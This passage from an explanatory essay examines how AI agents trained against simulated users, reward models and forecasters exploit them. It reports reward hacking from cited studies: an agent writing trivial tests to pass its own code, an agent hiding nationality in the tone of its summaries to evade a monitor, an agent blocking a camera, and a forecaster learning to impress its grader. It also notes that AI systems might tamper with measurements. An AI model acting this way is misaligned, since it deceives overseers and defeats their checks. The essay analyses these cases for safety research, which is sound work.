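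The experiment also affects how to read the main result of *LOGIGEN*. After the full training procedure, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 79.5 per cent of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in training and in this test. Much of the gain is probably real, because the training temperature was 1.0, at which the smaller experiment found no decline with GPT-4.1. But the score isn't directly comparable with the 80.0 per cent listed for GPT-5, which was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

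Zeng and colleagues describe raising the temperature as only a first step. A higher temperature varies what the simulator writes, but a simulated customer who always cooperates at a temperature of 0.1 will probably still cooperate most of the time at 1.0. They propose using several models as customers, giving them different personalities, and having them make mistakes and interrupt.

### Calibrating the simulated user

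Developers can also try to make the simulated user behave more like a real one. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, call this calibration. They first prove a limit on how far a policy's simulated score can differ from its real one. For a conversation of H rounds,

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · [H·δ₀ + (H − 1)·δ₁ + … + 1·δ_{H−1}].

R_max is the largest possible reward in one round. The δ for each round measures how much the simulator's probabilities for the user's next message differ from the real user's. An early error gets more weight because it can affect the reward of every later round.

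The simulation lemma uses the largest error in any situation, however rare. Here, δ is an average over the policy's conversations with real users, which developers can estimate more easily. But they need conversations with the current policy, and an estimate made before training may not hold afterwards.

With seven rounds and a δ of 0.1 in each, the limit is 2.8 times R_max. It grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, and Wang and colleagues use this growth to argue for calibration. But in their experiments the assistant receives a reward only at the end. In that case, the same proof gives a limit of 0.7 times R_max, which grows in proportion to the length.

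In the experiments, the assistant being trained is Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. It has two tasks: helping a user edit a document and helping a student with a maths problem.

1. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, plays the user in conversations with the untrained assistant.
2. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to reproduce these user messages and becomes the simulator. It sees the task, the correct answer and the conversation so far.
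3. The assistant practises with this simulator in conversations of up to seven rounds, 32 for each task.
4. The reward is the finished document's similarity to a target text, or 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The appendix shows that Wang and colleagues fit their simulator to messages from a larger simulator, Qwen3-235B, although they say in the main text that they fit it to real human conversations.

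The study compared this assistant with one that practised with an uncalibrated simulator, the same Qwen2.5-7B with only a prompt to act as a user. Another assistant learned from recorded conversations and never talked to a simulator during training. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Document similarity (0 to 100) | Correct maths answers | Length in document task (thousand tokens) |
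|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 | 2.47 |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 | 3.09 |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 | 4.00 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 | 2.27 |

On documents, the assistant did worse after training with the uncalibrated simulator than with no training, and it wrote about 60 per cent more text. As in *LOGIGEN*, the reward was based on comparing the result with a fixed target, so the decline can't have come from the assistant learning to flatter a judge.

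Wang and colleagues report that uncalibrated simulators accept wrong answers and give away the right one too readily. In the document task, the simulator's prompt contains the target text, so an assistant could earn a high reward by getting the simulator to reveal it. That skill would be useless with a user who withholds the text. This would explain the result, but Wang and colleagues don't count how often the simulator revealed the text in training.

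In maths, calibrating the simulator added only 2.2 percentage points, or about four of the 200 test problems. That is less than the variation between runs with the uncalibrated simulator. Practising with either simulator gave better results than learning from recorded conversations.

The test also favours the calibrated simulator, because Qwen3-235B played the user and that simulator had learned to imitate Qwen3-235B. The test is therefore independent only of the uncalibrated simulator, although Wang and colleagues call it independent of the simulator used in training. They have shown that an assistant does better with a particular user after practising with an imitation of that user. Suh and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that calibration helps with people, because their simulator learned from real users' messages and real people compared the assistants.

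### An audit of a simulator

A policy's score can rise because it has found something that works in reality or something that works only on the simulator. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on loopholes in regulations that required telling these apart. The policy reads a set of rules and a scoring scheme, then writes a plan for earning a high score. The simulator, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, predicts their effects from written instructions, and calculates the score. A high-scoring plan might exploit a gap in the rules or the way Gemini reads plans.

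Liu and colleagues first had people check the translation of plans into actions. Two people independently judged each of 64 plans, which came from early, middle and late in training and covered 32 sets of rules. The judges saw the plan, the allowed actions, the actions the simulator had recorded and its reasoning, but not the score.

| Plans | Number | Judgments accepting the simulator's reading | Accepted by both people |
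|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator recorded at least one action | 46 | 85.9% | 73.9% |
| Simulator recorded no action | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 64 | 89.8% | 81.2% |

Both people rejected the simulator's reading of only one plan, so gross misreading is unlikely to explain the scores in general. But the plans without recorded actions raise the overall acceptance rate, and at least one person objected to about a quarter of the readings of the other plans. Seeing the simulator's reasoning may also have made people more willing to accept its reading.

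Liu and colleagues did not choose the sample for high scores, though exploitation would tend to be most common among the highest-scoring plans. They also don't report whether misreadings became more common later in training, which would be a warning sign. The check covers only the translation into actions, so it could not detect errors in the predicted effects or the final calculation.

Their second check tests whether the policy can predict which of two plans the simulator scored higher. They formed 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt at the same stage of training. In each pair, one plan had scored above zero and the other had not. They showed the policy's language model both plans and asked which would score higher, then asked again with the order reversed.

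The model picked the successful plan in 53.7 per cent of the 882 answers, against 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0 per cent when the successful plan came first and 41.5 per cent when it came second, so it tended to favour the plan it read first. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy can't reliably anticipate the simulator, and they take this as evidence that its strategies target the rules rather than the simulator's preferences.

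That conclusion doesn't follow from the test, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more likely whether or not the model can explain or recognise what they have in common. The controller in the fireball game learned to extinguish fireballs although it could not answer questions. Similarly, a language model could learn to use a phrase that Gemini overrates and still fail to pick the better of two plans when asked.

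The same result would also count against the explanation that Liu and colleagues prefer, which is that successful plans exploit gaps in the rules. The prompt contains the rules and the scoring scheme, so a model that understood those gaps should be able to recognise the successful plan. The model's failure to do so therefore doesn't favour gaps in the rules over quirks of the simulator.

A high success rate would also have been ambiguous, because a model can predict a score from the rules or from the simulator's habits. A more informative test would score the same plans with a second simulator that uses a different model but the same written instructions. If the first simulator's scores rose during training and the second's did not, the policy would probably be exploiting the first simulator.

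### Testing with an unseen simulator

An agent may score lower with an unfamiliar simulated user because that user is more difficult, so a lower score doesn't prove that the agent has exploited the habits of the one it trained with. To look for exploitation, developers have to track the agent's scores with both users throughout training.

| Training step | Success with the training simulator | Success with an unseen simulator | Difference |
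|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 600 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The 10-point gap at the start comes from a difference in difficulty between the two simulated users, since the agent has not yet trained with either. By step 600, the agent has improved with both, so most of what it learned carries over to the unseen user. After that, its success rises by 5 points with the training simulator and falls by 10 with the unseen one. This pattern suggests going back to the version from step 600. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern, except that their agent's test scores with the training simulator stayed level.

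Once developers use the unseen simulator to choose a version, its score for that version is likely to be too high, just as the highest of several forecasts tends to be. They need another simulator, or people, to measure how good the chosen version is.

*MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents with nine simulators they had not seen in training. The paper's own simulator was trained on human conversations and then by reinforcement learning on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it in eight environments did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, whichever of the nine models played the user in the test. Because the result held with all nine, it is much less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one of them.

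Even nine language models simulating users can share a fault, such as stating their requirements more completely than people do. An agent that never asks for missing details would then do well with all of them. Developers can look for such faults by deliberately changing the simulated user. *Not Every User Says It All* varies only how much of the user's reply reaches the agent. The trained agent already asked for most of the lost identifiers, and prompting it to ask more questions helped little. It had more trouble recognising which requirement was still unresolved before it acted. Tests like this find only the weaknesses that their designers thought to look for.

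### Reading high-reward conversations

People can learn how an agent earns its reward by reading its conversations, but not from a falling score. They might notice, for example, that the simulated user keeps pasting in parts of the target document.

If an exploit occurs in 1 per cent of conversations, a random sample of 64 has a 53 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. Reviewers are more likely to find it if they read the conversations with the highest rewards and compare them with early conversations about the same tasks. An exploit that raises the reward only slightly may still not appear among the highest-reward conversations.

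Readers can also overlook an exploit that is visible in the conversation. In the kettle example, the simulated customer volunteers the missing details after a polite question, and nothing looks wrong. To notice the exploit, a reader would have to know how often real customers do this. Recorded conversations with real customers could provide that rate, if the agents in them asked similar questions.

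Language models can read far more conversations than people can. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a language-model detector used in training models to simulate human behaviour. The detector flags behaviour aimed at the judge that gives the reward, and the model being trained then loses reward. The rate of detected behaviour fell from roughly 20–25 per cent to nearly zero.

Such a fall may mean that the model has stopped exploiting the judge, or that it has learned forms of exploitation that the detector doesn't recognise, since training rewards both equally. People, or a second detector not used in training, would have to check conversations that the first detector passed.

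### Trials with real users

A trial with real users can reveal faults that all simulators share, because it doesn't depend on any simulator being realistic, but it needs many participants. Suppose an agent succeeds with 60 per cent of real customers before the last stage of training and 55 per cent afterwards. Developers would need about 1,500 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop at the usual significance level. A smaller trial could easily miss the drop.

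The choice of measure matters as much as the number of participants. Participants rated the two shopping chatbots almost equally before they learned what they had bought, although one chatbot had made false claims. A satisfaction rating at the end of a conversation would miss the same fault in a customer-service agent. A database check can find a wrong order that the customer hasn't noticed, but it can also be too strict, as Zhou and colleagues found with τ-bench.

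An agent may do poorly with real customers because it learned to exploit its simulator, or because they ask about things that the training tasks never covered. To separate these causes, developers can have people play the customers in the same tasks that the simulator used, and compare versions of the agent from different stages of training.

To check the *LOGIGEN* result, people could play the τ²-Bench customers with two versions of the low-temperature agent, one from around step 650 and one from the end of training. If the later version also did worse with people, the decline with GPT-4.1 would have correctly indicated a worse agent. If the two versions did equally well, the decline would reflect GPT-4.1 more than the agent.

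## How to train the forecaster when outcomes arrive late

The forecaster in the loan example predicts a whole year, so its developers need a year to find out whether a forecast was right. They can shorten the wait by rewarding each forecast for predicting the next one, but small biases then add up. The real outcome also shows only what happened after the advice the user received. Software engineers avoid both problems when they can test several changes to a program from the same starting point.

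### A forecaster trained to impress

*Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model called Requiem in 2032. Its forecasts for the next week or two are well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. In August, a user asks it about November's presidential election. The answer is more polished than its short-range forecasts, but events over the following weeks turn out differently, even on points Requiem can normally predict.

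The fault lies in its training. The developers always gave the reward soon after the answer, so they could reward accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month. For longer questions, a reward model graded the forecast immediately. Requiem therefore learned to forecast the next month accurately, but for anything later it learned to write forecasts that impressed the reward model. Arun assumes that Requiem was largely capable of predicting the election well but was never rewarded for it.

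Requiem would be a poor source of reward for the loan chatbot, because it learned to be accurate for only the first of the twelve months. It might give a high score to any advice that fits a convincing story, such as a larger loan that leads to a better job. The chatbot would then learn to give advice that scores well under the reward model that graded Requiem, even though that reward model isn't used in the chatbot's training. Testing Requiem on one-month questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

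### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun proposes replacing the three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts.

1. On 7 August, the model predicts the forecast it will give on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts the forecast it will give on 7 October. The developers reward the August forecast according to how close it came to this one.
3. On 7 October, it predicts the election result. The developers reward the September forecast in the same way.
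4. On 7 November, the result is known, and the developers reward the October forecast for its accuracy.

Let X be 1 if a certain candidate wins and 0 otherwise. A calibrated October forecast is the average of X given what the model knows in October, and a calibrated September forecast is the average October forecast given what it knows in September. By the law of iterated expectations,

E[ E[X | October] | September ] = E[X | September],

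so the September forecast is also the candidate's chance of winning as seen from September. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely in September, and the October forecast will be 80 per cent after good news and 40 per cent after bad. The September forecast should be 60 per cent, which is also the candidate's overall chance of winning. The same step leads back to August.

The scoring rule has to reward predicting the average. Squared error does, but absolute error rewards predicting the median. If October's forecast of a candidate's chance of winning has a 60 per cent chance of being 50 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of being 100 per cent, the median is 50 per cent. The candidate's chance of winning is the average, 70 per cent.

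A forecaster needs more than calibration to be useful for training. If it gave all four answers in the loan table their average score of 0.4, it could be calibrated overall, but the chatbot would learn nothing from the scores.

The proposal resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method that updates an estimate V(s) of future reward towards the estimate for the next state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

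The election chain has no reward r before the result and no discounting, so γ = 1. If the August forecast is 0.55, the September forecast is 0.65 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the update moves the model's August forecast to 0.56. Arun's aim differs from that of ordinary temporal difference learning. The developers tell the model how they will reward it, hoping that a capable model will forecast well even before this training changes it.

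### Twelve small biases

Suppose the loan forecaster uses twelve monthly links to predict the chance that a borrower misses no payments during the year. The true chance is 40 per cent, and each link adds an upward bias of one percentage point. The last forecast then averages 41 per cent. The forecast before it predicts that 41 and adds another point, giving 42. The first forecast averages 52 per cent, twelve points too high.

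This bias barely lowers the rewards. With squared error, a bias of b adds b² to the average penalty, so a one-point bias adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 for each link. A twelve-point bias in a single year-ahead forecast would add 0.12² = 0.0144, which is 144 times as much.

The bias in one link is also hard to detect. If forecasts typically move by 10 points a month, developers need about 800 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point bias in an early link. They need about 10,000 for the last link, because a yes-or-no outcome varies more than a forecast does. Comparing the first forecasts directly with the outcomes would take only about 130 questions, but developers would have to wait a year.

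Some errors count only once, however long the chain is. Having too little information about a borrower's job, for example, limits how accurate the final forecast can be, but the links don't add to that error. Arun says that bias builds up when it affects every link, such as when the model predicts that its next forecast will lean in a certain direction.

How fast the bias builds up depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the average of the next forecast is q, and the model chooses its forecast p to maximise its expected reward plus a small bonus for optimism, c·p. With squared error, the best choice is p = q + c/2, so every link adds the same amount, which is the example's one percentage point when c is 0.02. A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and under this rule the bias grows exponentially. If each link raises the forecast of an unlikely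 event by a tenth of its value, a 1 per cent chance becomes 3.1 per cent after twelve links.

A forecast that perfectly matches a biased successor gets the full reward, so training has to remove such biases from the last forecast first, then from the one before it, and so on back to the start. Arun expects faster correction because each biased forecast differs from the one that follows it. Developers can begin sooner with questions that are already close to resolving, such as those about borrowers in the eleventh month of an existing loan.

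### Where the chain fails

Training needs the real outcome at the end, because without it the model could forecast 70 per cent every month on every question, and each forecast would match the next. Developers therefore have to keep control of the reward and the measurements until the question resolves. Arun warns that AI systems might take over the reward or tamper with the measurements before then, and recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before AI systems could do either.

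A forecast can also make itself come true. If a bank sees a forecast that the user will probably default and raises her interest rate, she becomes more likely to default. In Arun's example, several AI companies read a forecast that their competitors will release faster, so each of them releases faster too.

The method depends on what reward the model expects. If the model expects an immediate grade for style, it may still write forecasts to impress. Arun also limits the proposal to models that pursue reward, or something similar, over a short period. It would not help with a model that had simply acquired a tendency to flatter.

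Arun advises against using these forecasts as the reward for another model, which training the loan chatbot would require. Arun calls the method "pretty fragile to optimization pressure" because a policy trained on forecasts of some measurement could learn to manipulate the measurement. Arun reports no experiments, so we also don't know how well the chain works when people only read the forecasts.

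Developers can shorten the wait more simply by asking about events that have already happened but are missing from the model's training text. If that text ends in June 2025, they can ask for a forecast of June 2026 and grade it immediately. This would reward accuracy on year-long forecasts, which Requiem's training never did. They would have to keep later information out of the model's sources, and a model that can tell past questions from open ones might still answer them differently. Past events also can't provide outcomes for advice that nobody has received yet.

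### Answers that nobody received

The loan simulator scores four pieces of advice, but a real user receives only one of them, so there is never a real outcome to correct the forecasts for the other three.

Comparing users who received different advice can be misleading, because the chatbot doesn't choose at random which advice each user gets. The table gives invented figures for the share of users who would still be paying all their bills after a year.

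| Advice | Salaried users | Self-employed users | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow $9,000 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Repair the old car | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

Suppose the chatbot recommends the loan to salaried users and the repair to self-employed ones. The records then show 90 per cent for the loan and 70 per cent for the repair, so a forecaster trained on them would rate the loan higher, although the repair is better for both groups. Adding each user's job to the forecaster's inputs wouldn't solve this, because the records contain no salaried user who was advised to choose the repair.

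The missing outcomes also make underestimates last longer than overestimates. If the forecaster overrates the loan, the chatbot recommends it, borrowers get into trouble, and training on their outcomes corrects the error. But the chatbot stops recommending the repair if the forecaster underrates it, so no new outcomes arrive to correct that mistake.

Developers can fix this by choosing the advice at random for some users. With equal numbers in each group, the records would show 70 per cent for the loan and 82.5 per cent for the repair. Some users will ignore the advice, but the comparison still measures the effect of giving it, which is what the chatbot's reward should reflect.

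Random assignment gives some users advice that the developers believe is worse. If 5 per cent of 10,000 users get one of four answers at random, each answer goes to 125 people. With groups of that size, the developers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points between two answers, but they would often miss smaller differences. They also learn only average effects, because they see how each user's year turns out after only one of the answers.

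### Testing every change from the same state

Developers can restore a software system to a saved state, so they can try every option on it. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this to train a forecaster for coding agents. An agent's change to one program can break others that depend on it, even if the changed program passes its own tests. The forecaster has to predict which programs a change will break.

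1. An automated system restores the software to a saved state and checks that it works.
2. It makes one candidate change, runs tests throughout the system and records what broke.
3. It restores the same state and tries the next candidate.
4. A language model learns to predict the broken programs from a description of the change and an incomplete map of which programs depend on which.

Every candidate starts from the same state, so any difference in the damage comes from the changes. Ordinary records of an agent's work contain only one change per state, so they can't provide this comparison.

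After a short phase of learning from examples, reinforcement learning rewards the forecaster mainly for its F1 score against the test results. F1 is

2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses).

If a change breaks programs A, B and C and the forecaster names B, C and D, it gets two right, with one false alarm and one miss, so its F1 score is 4/6, or 0.67. The score comes from tests that actually ran, so the forecaster can't gain reward by impressing a judge, the way Requiem did.

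On 90 changes to artificial systems not used in training, the forecaster's average F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.43 for a method that flags every program that the dependency map connects to the change. About 35 per cent of the broken programs were connected to the change only through links missing from the map. The forecaster did better on these programs, while the map-based method did better where the map was complete. When each method chose among several changes, the forecaster's choice broke on average 0.59 more services than the best option, compared with 1.43 more for the map-based method's choice.

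In the main experiment, the trained language model was itself the agent. Before each change, it could update programs at risk so that they would keep working. Its score was

1 − 0.25 × services left broken − 0.05 × (preventive fixes + 1).

Su and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one and with their own small versions of two earlier methods, CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld. Both methods train a model to predict what the agent itself will observe.

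| Agent | Score, artificial systems | Services left broken | Score, real software libraries | Services left broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.721 | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.387 |
| CWM | 0.740 | 0.499 | 0.548 | 0.351 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 0.754 | 0.447 | 0.571 | 0.360 |
| Trained on test results | 0.773 | 0.363 | 0.613 | 0.309 |

The agent improved on the artificial systems by leaving fewer services broken. On the real libraries, the formula implies that this accounted for only about an eighth of the gain. The rest came from making roughly three fewer preventive fixes per task, so the agent had mainly learned which programs didn't need protection.

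Su and colleagues say that telling how much of the gain comes specifically from learning consequences would require a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler statistical model also predicted breakage more accurately on the artificial systems. Real tests worked better still when their cost was low. In a separate experiment, testing every program at a cost of 0.01 each scored 0.826, compared with 0.757 for plans based on forecasts.

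The forecaster predicts only one step ahead, and the tests finish soon after the change. These would miss a fault that appears after weeks of use, so the experiment doesn't solve the problem of late outcomes. Su and colleagues also didn't use the forecaster to reward another model.

### Predicting accurately and choosing well

A forecaster can be accurate on average and still choose badly. Suppose change X breaks program A, while change Y breaks programs B, C and D.

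| Forecaster | Prediction for X | Prediction for Y | Average F1 | Change chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | E | A, E, F | 0 | X |
| Second | A, B | B | 0.58 | Y |

The first forecaster identifies none of the broken programs correctly, but it chooses the less harmful change because it ranks the changes correctly. The second is more accurate about which programs break but chooses the more harmful change. If the task were to protect the programs at risk, the second would be more useful because it identifies some of them.

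Su and colleagues found the same pattern. Forecasters that put a larger share of pairs of changes in the right order tended to make choices that caused less extra damage, with a correlation of −0.93. The correlation between F1 and extra damage was only −0.56. The team also added errors to the true test results until their F1 matched the trained forecaster's. The corrupted results led to better choices between changes, but the trained forecaster led to better plans for preventive fixes.

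Training compares answers to the same question, so developers should test whether a forecaster that supplies rewards ranks those answers correctly. For loan advice, they would need the randomly assigned answers for this test, and could compare only averages over groups of similar users.

### Rewarding each step by judgement

An overseer can judge a step in advance without waiting for any outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train agents on such judgements to prevent exploits that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action for its immediate reward and for all the reward that later steps bring. Under MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

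r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. An action gets no credit for rewards from later steps, so preparing an exploit brings a reward only if the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent began to exploit this gap after about 500 training steps. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each time with a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent earned a high reward, but its program did badly on a separate set of good tests.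 With MONA and the same ratings, the agent earned less reward and wrote better programs.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses did so in 70 per cent of cases. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

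The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with doubt. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

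In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it used one box to block the camera that would have ended the episode, then collected the reward for both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box. The agent blocked the camera more often when it received credit for rewards further in the future.

These results show that MONA can remove exploits in which an early step prepares a later one, at least in tasks designed to make such exploits easy to find. The rater may have contributed to the programming result. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that the rater probably favoured thorough tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. If it had rated trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer either.

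MONA also stops an agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol would be hard or impossible to learn with MONA. In 2025 they thought the systems of the time didn't need it and proposed it for much more capable ones.

### Simulated outcomes bring the exploit back

Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's judgement with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decision.

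This was reward hacking rather than simulator exploitation. The simulator correctly predicted which summaries would lead to rewarded decisions, but the reward didn't distinguish decisions based on income from decisions based on nationality. Lindner told Filan that even a perfect simulator or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, would let the later reward influence the present step again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank simulated outcomes below an overseer's own prediction as a way to produce approval.

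### Mistakes within a single step

Approval is still a forecast, and under MONA real outcomes may not be used to correct it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the total reward an expert would earn after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Actual overseers make mistakes, and the agent can gain reward from any mistake it can exploit in a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs removed the gain in reward from doing this.

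In the loan procedure, the chatbot's whole answer is one step, so MONA would only replace the simulated year with an overseer's opinion of the advice, which is foresight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent the flattery that such feedback rewards. They note that Liang and colleagues use simulated hindsight to counter this flattery. But they argue that for future, much more capable systems, it will be safer to keep foresight feedback and improve the overseer by other means.

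Filan raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who imagines the future can approve the first step of a bad plan. If an AI system writes the opening of a book, the overseer may correctly foresee that the book will sell well but miss that it will turn into propaganda. Lindner agreed that MONA could reward such a plan but thought training was unlikely to find it. In his view, an overseer who can foresee the good result will usually notice the bad way of reaching it. Filan pointed out that noticing the method is harder when the AI system hands the work to someone else, such as a company, because the overseer then knows only the goal.

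Farquhar, Lindner and Shah were asked a related question about their blog post on MONA: would an agent learn to please its judges without getting anything done? The reply was that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, but would then approve going back, so the agent would be slow rather than useless. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. Both points assume that mistakes show up soon and are easy to undo, whereas a user who has signed a three-year loan may not discover the mistake until winter.
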